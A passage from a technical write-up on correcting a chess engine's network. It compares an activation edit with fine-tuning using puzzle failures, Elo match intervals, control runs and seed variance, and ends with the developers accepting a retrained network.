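The activation edit does better on the general tests. It causes a third as many new puzzle failures as fine-tuning, and its match interval, from −3.0 to +1.4 Elo, stays within the allowed loss of 5 Elo. The interval for fine-tuning runs from −6.8 to −2.4, so the loss could exceed 5 Elo and fine-tuning fails the match test.

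Fine-tuning does better on the nearby positions. The activation edit lowers the share of right moves by 24 points on contrast positions and 27 on look-alikes, far beyond the limit. It seems to make the network avoid this kind of exchange whether or not the exchange wins. None of the 50 random directions lowers the share of right moves on contrast positions below 93%, so the damage comes from the edit vector's direction rather than its length.

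The match could not have revealed this. If such positions occur in one game in 250, and the edit turns a quarter of those wins into draws, the average score falls by 0.0005, or about 0.35 Elo.

Most of the loss from fine-tuning also occurs in the sham run. The difference between the two match results is −0.7 ± 3.1 Elo, so the corrective positions may have caused none of it. However, the developers can't subtract the sham loss before applying the limit, because the corrected network would still play 4.6 Elo worse. A random weight change of equal length causes only 12 new puzzle failures and gives a match result of −0.2 ± 2.2 Elo, so the distance the weights moved doesn't explain the loss, and the training settings are the likely cause.

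The five fine-tuning runs scored −1.9, −3.4, −4.5, −5.6 and −7.6 Elo, in matches of 8,000 games each. That spread is no larger than chance would produce in matches of this length, so it isn't evidence that some seeds are better than others. The average loss was 4.6 Elo, and reporting only the first result would have understated it by more than half.

The developers reject the activation edit because it replaces one predictable error with another, and an opponent who noticed the new error could exploit it. Someone interested only in average results might still accept the edit, since the edited network would make fewer mistakes in this ending than the original if all these positions were equally common.

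They then repeat the fine-tuning with a fifth of the learning rate and more steps, until the network again reaches about 83% on the positions used to compare correction sizes. The first results influenced this decision, so the new network needs new test positions. They name the seed in advance and test only the network trained with it.

The corrected network gets 84% of the new target positions right and 82% of the same-answer positions. It loses 2 points on contrast positions and 3 on look-alikes, and fails 70 (0.8%) of the puzzles solved before the correction. The match results are −1.3 ± 2.2 Elo at one visit and −0.9 ± 3.4 at 800 visits. Every interval is within the limits set at the start, so the developers accept the correction.
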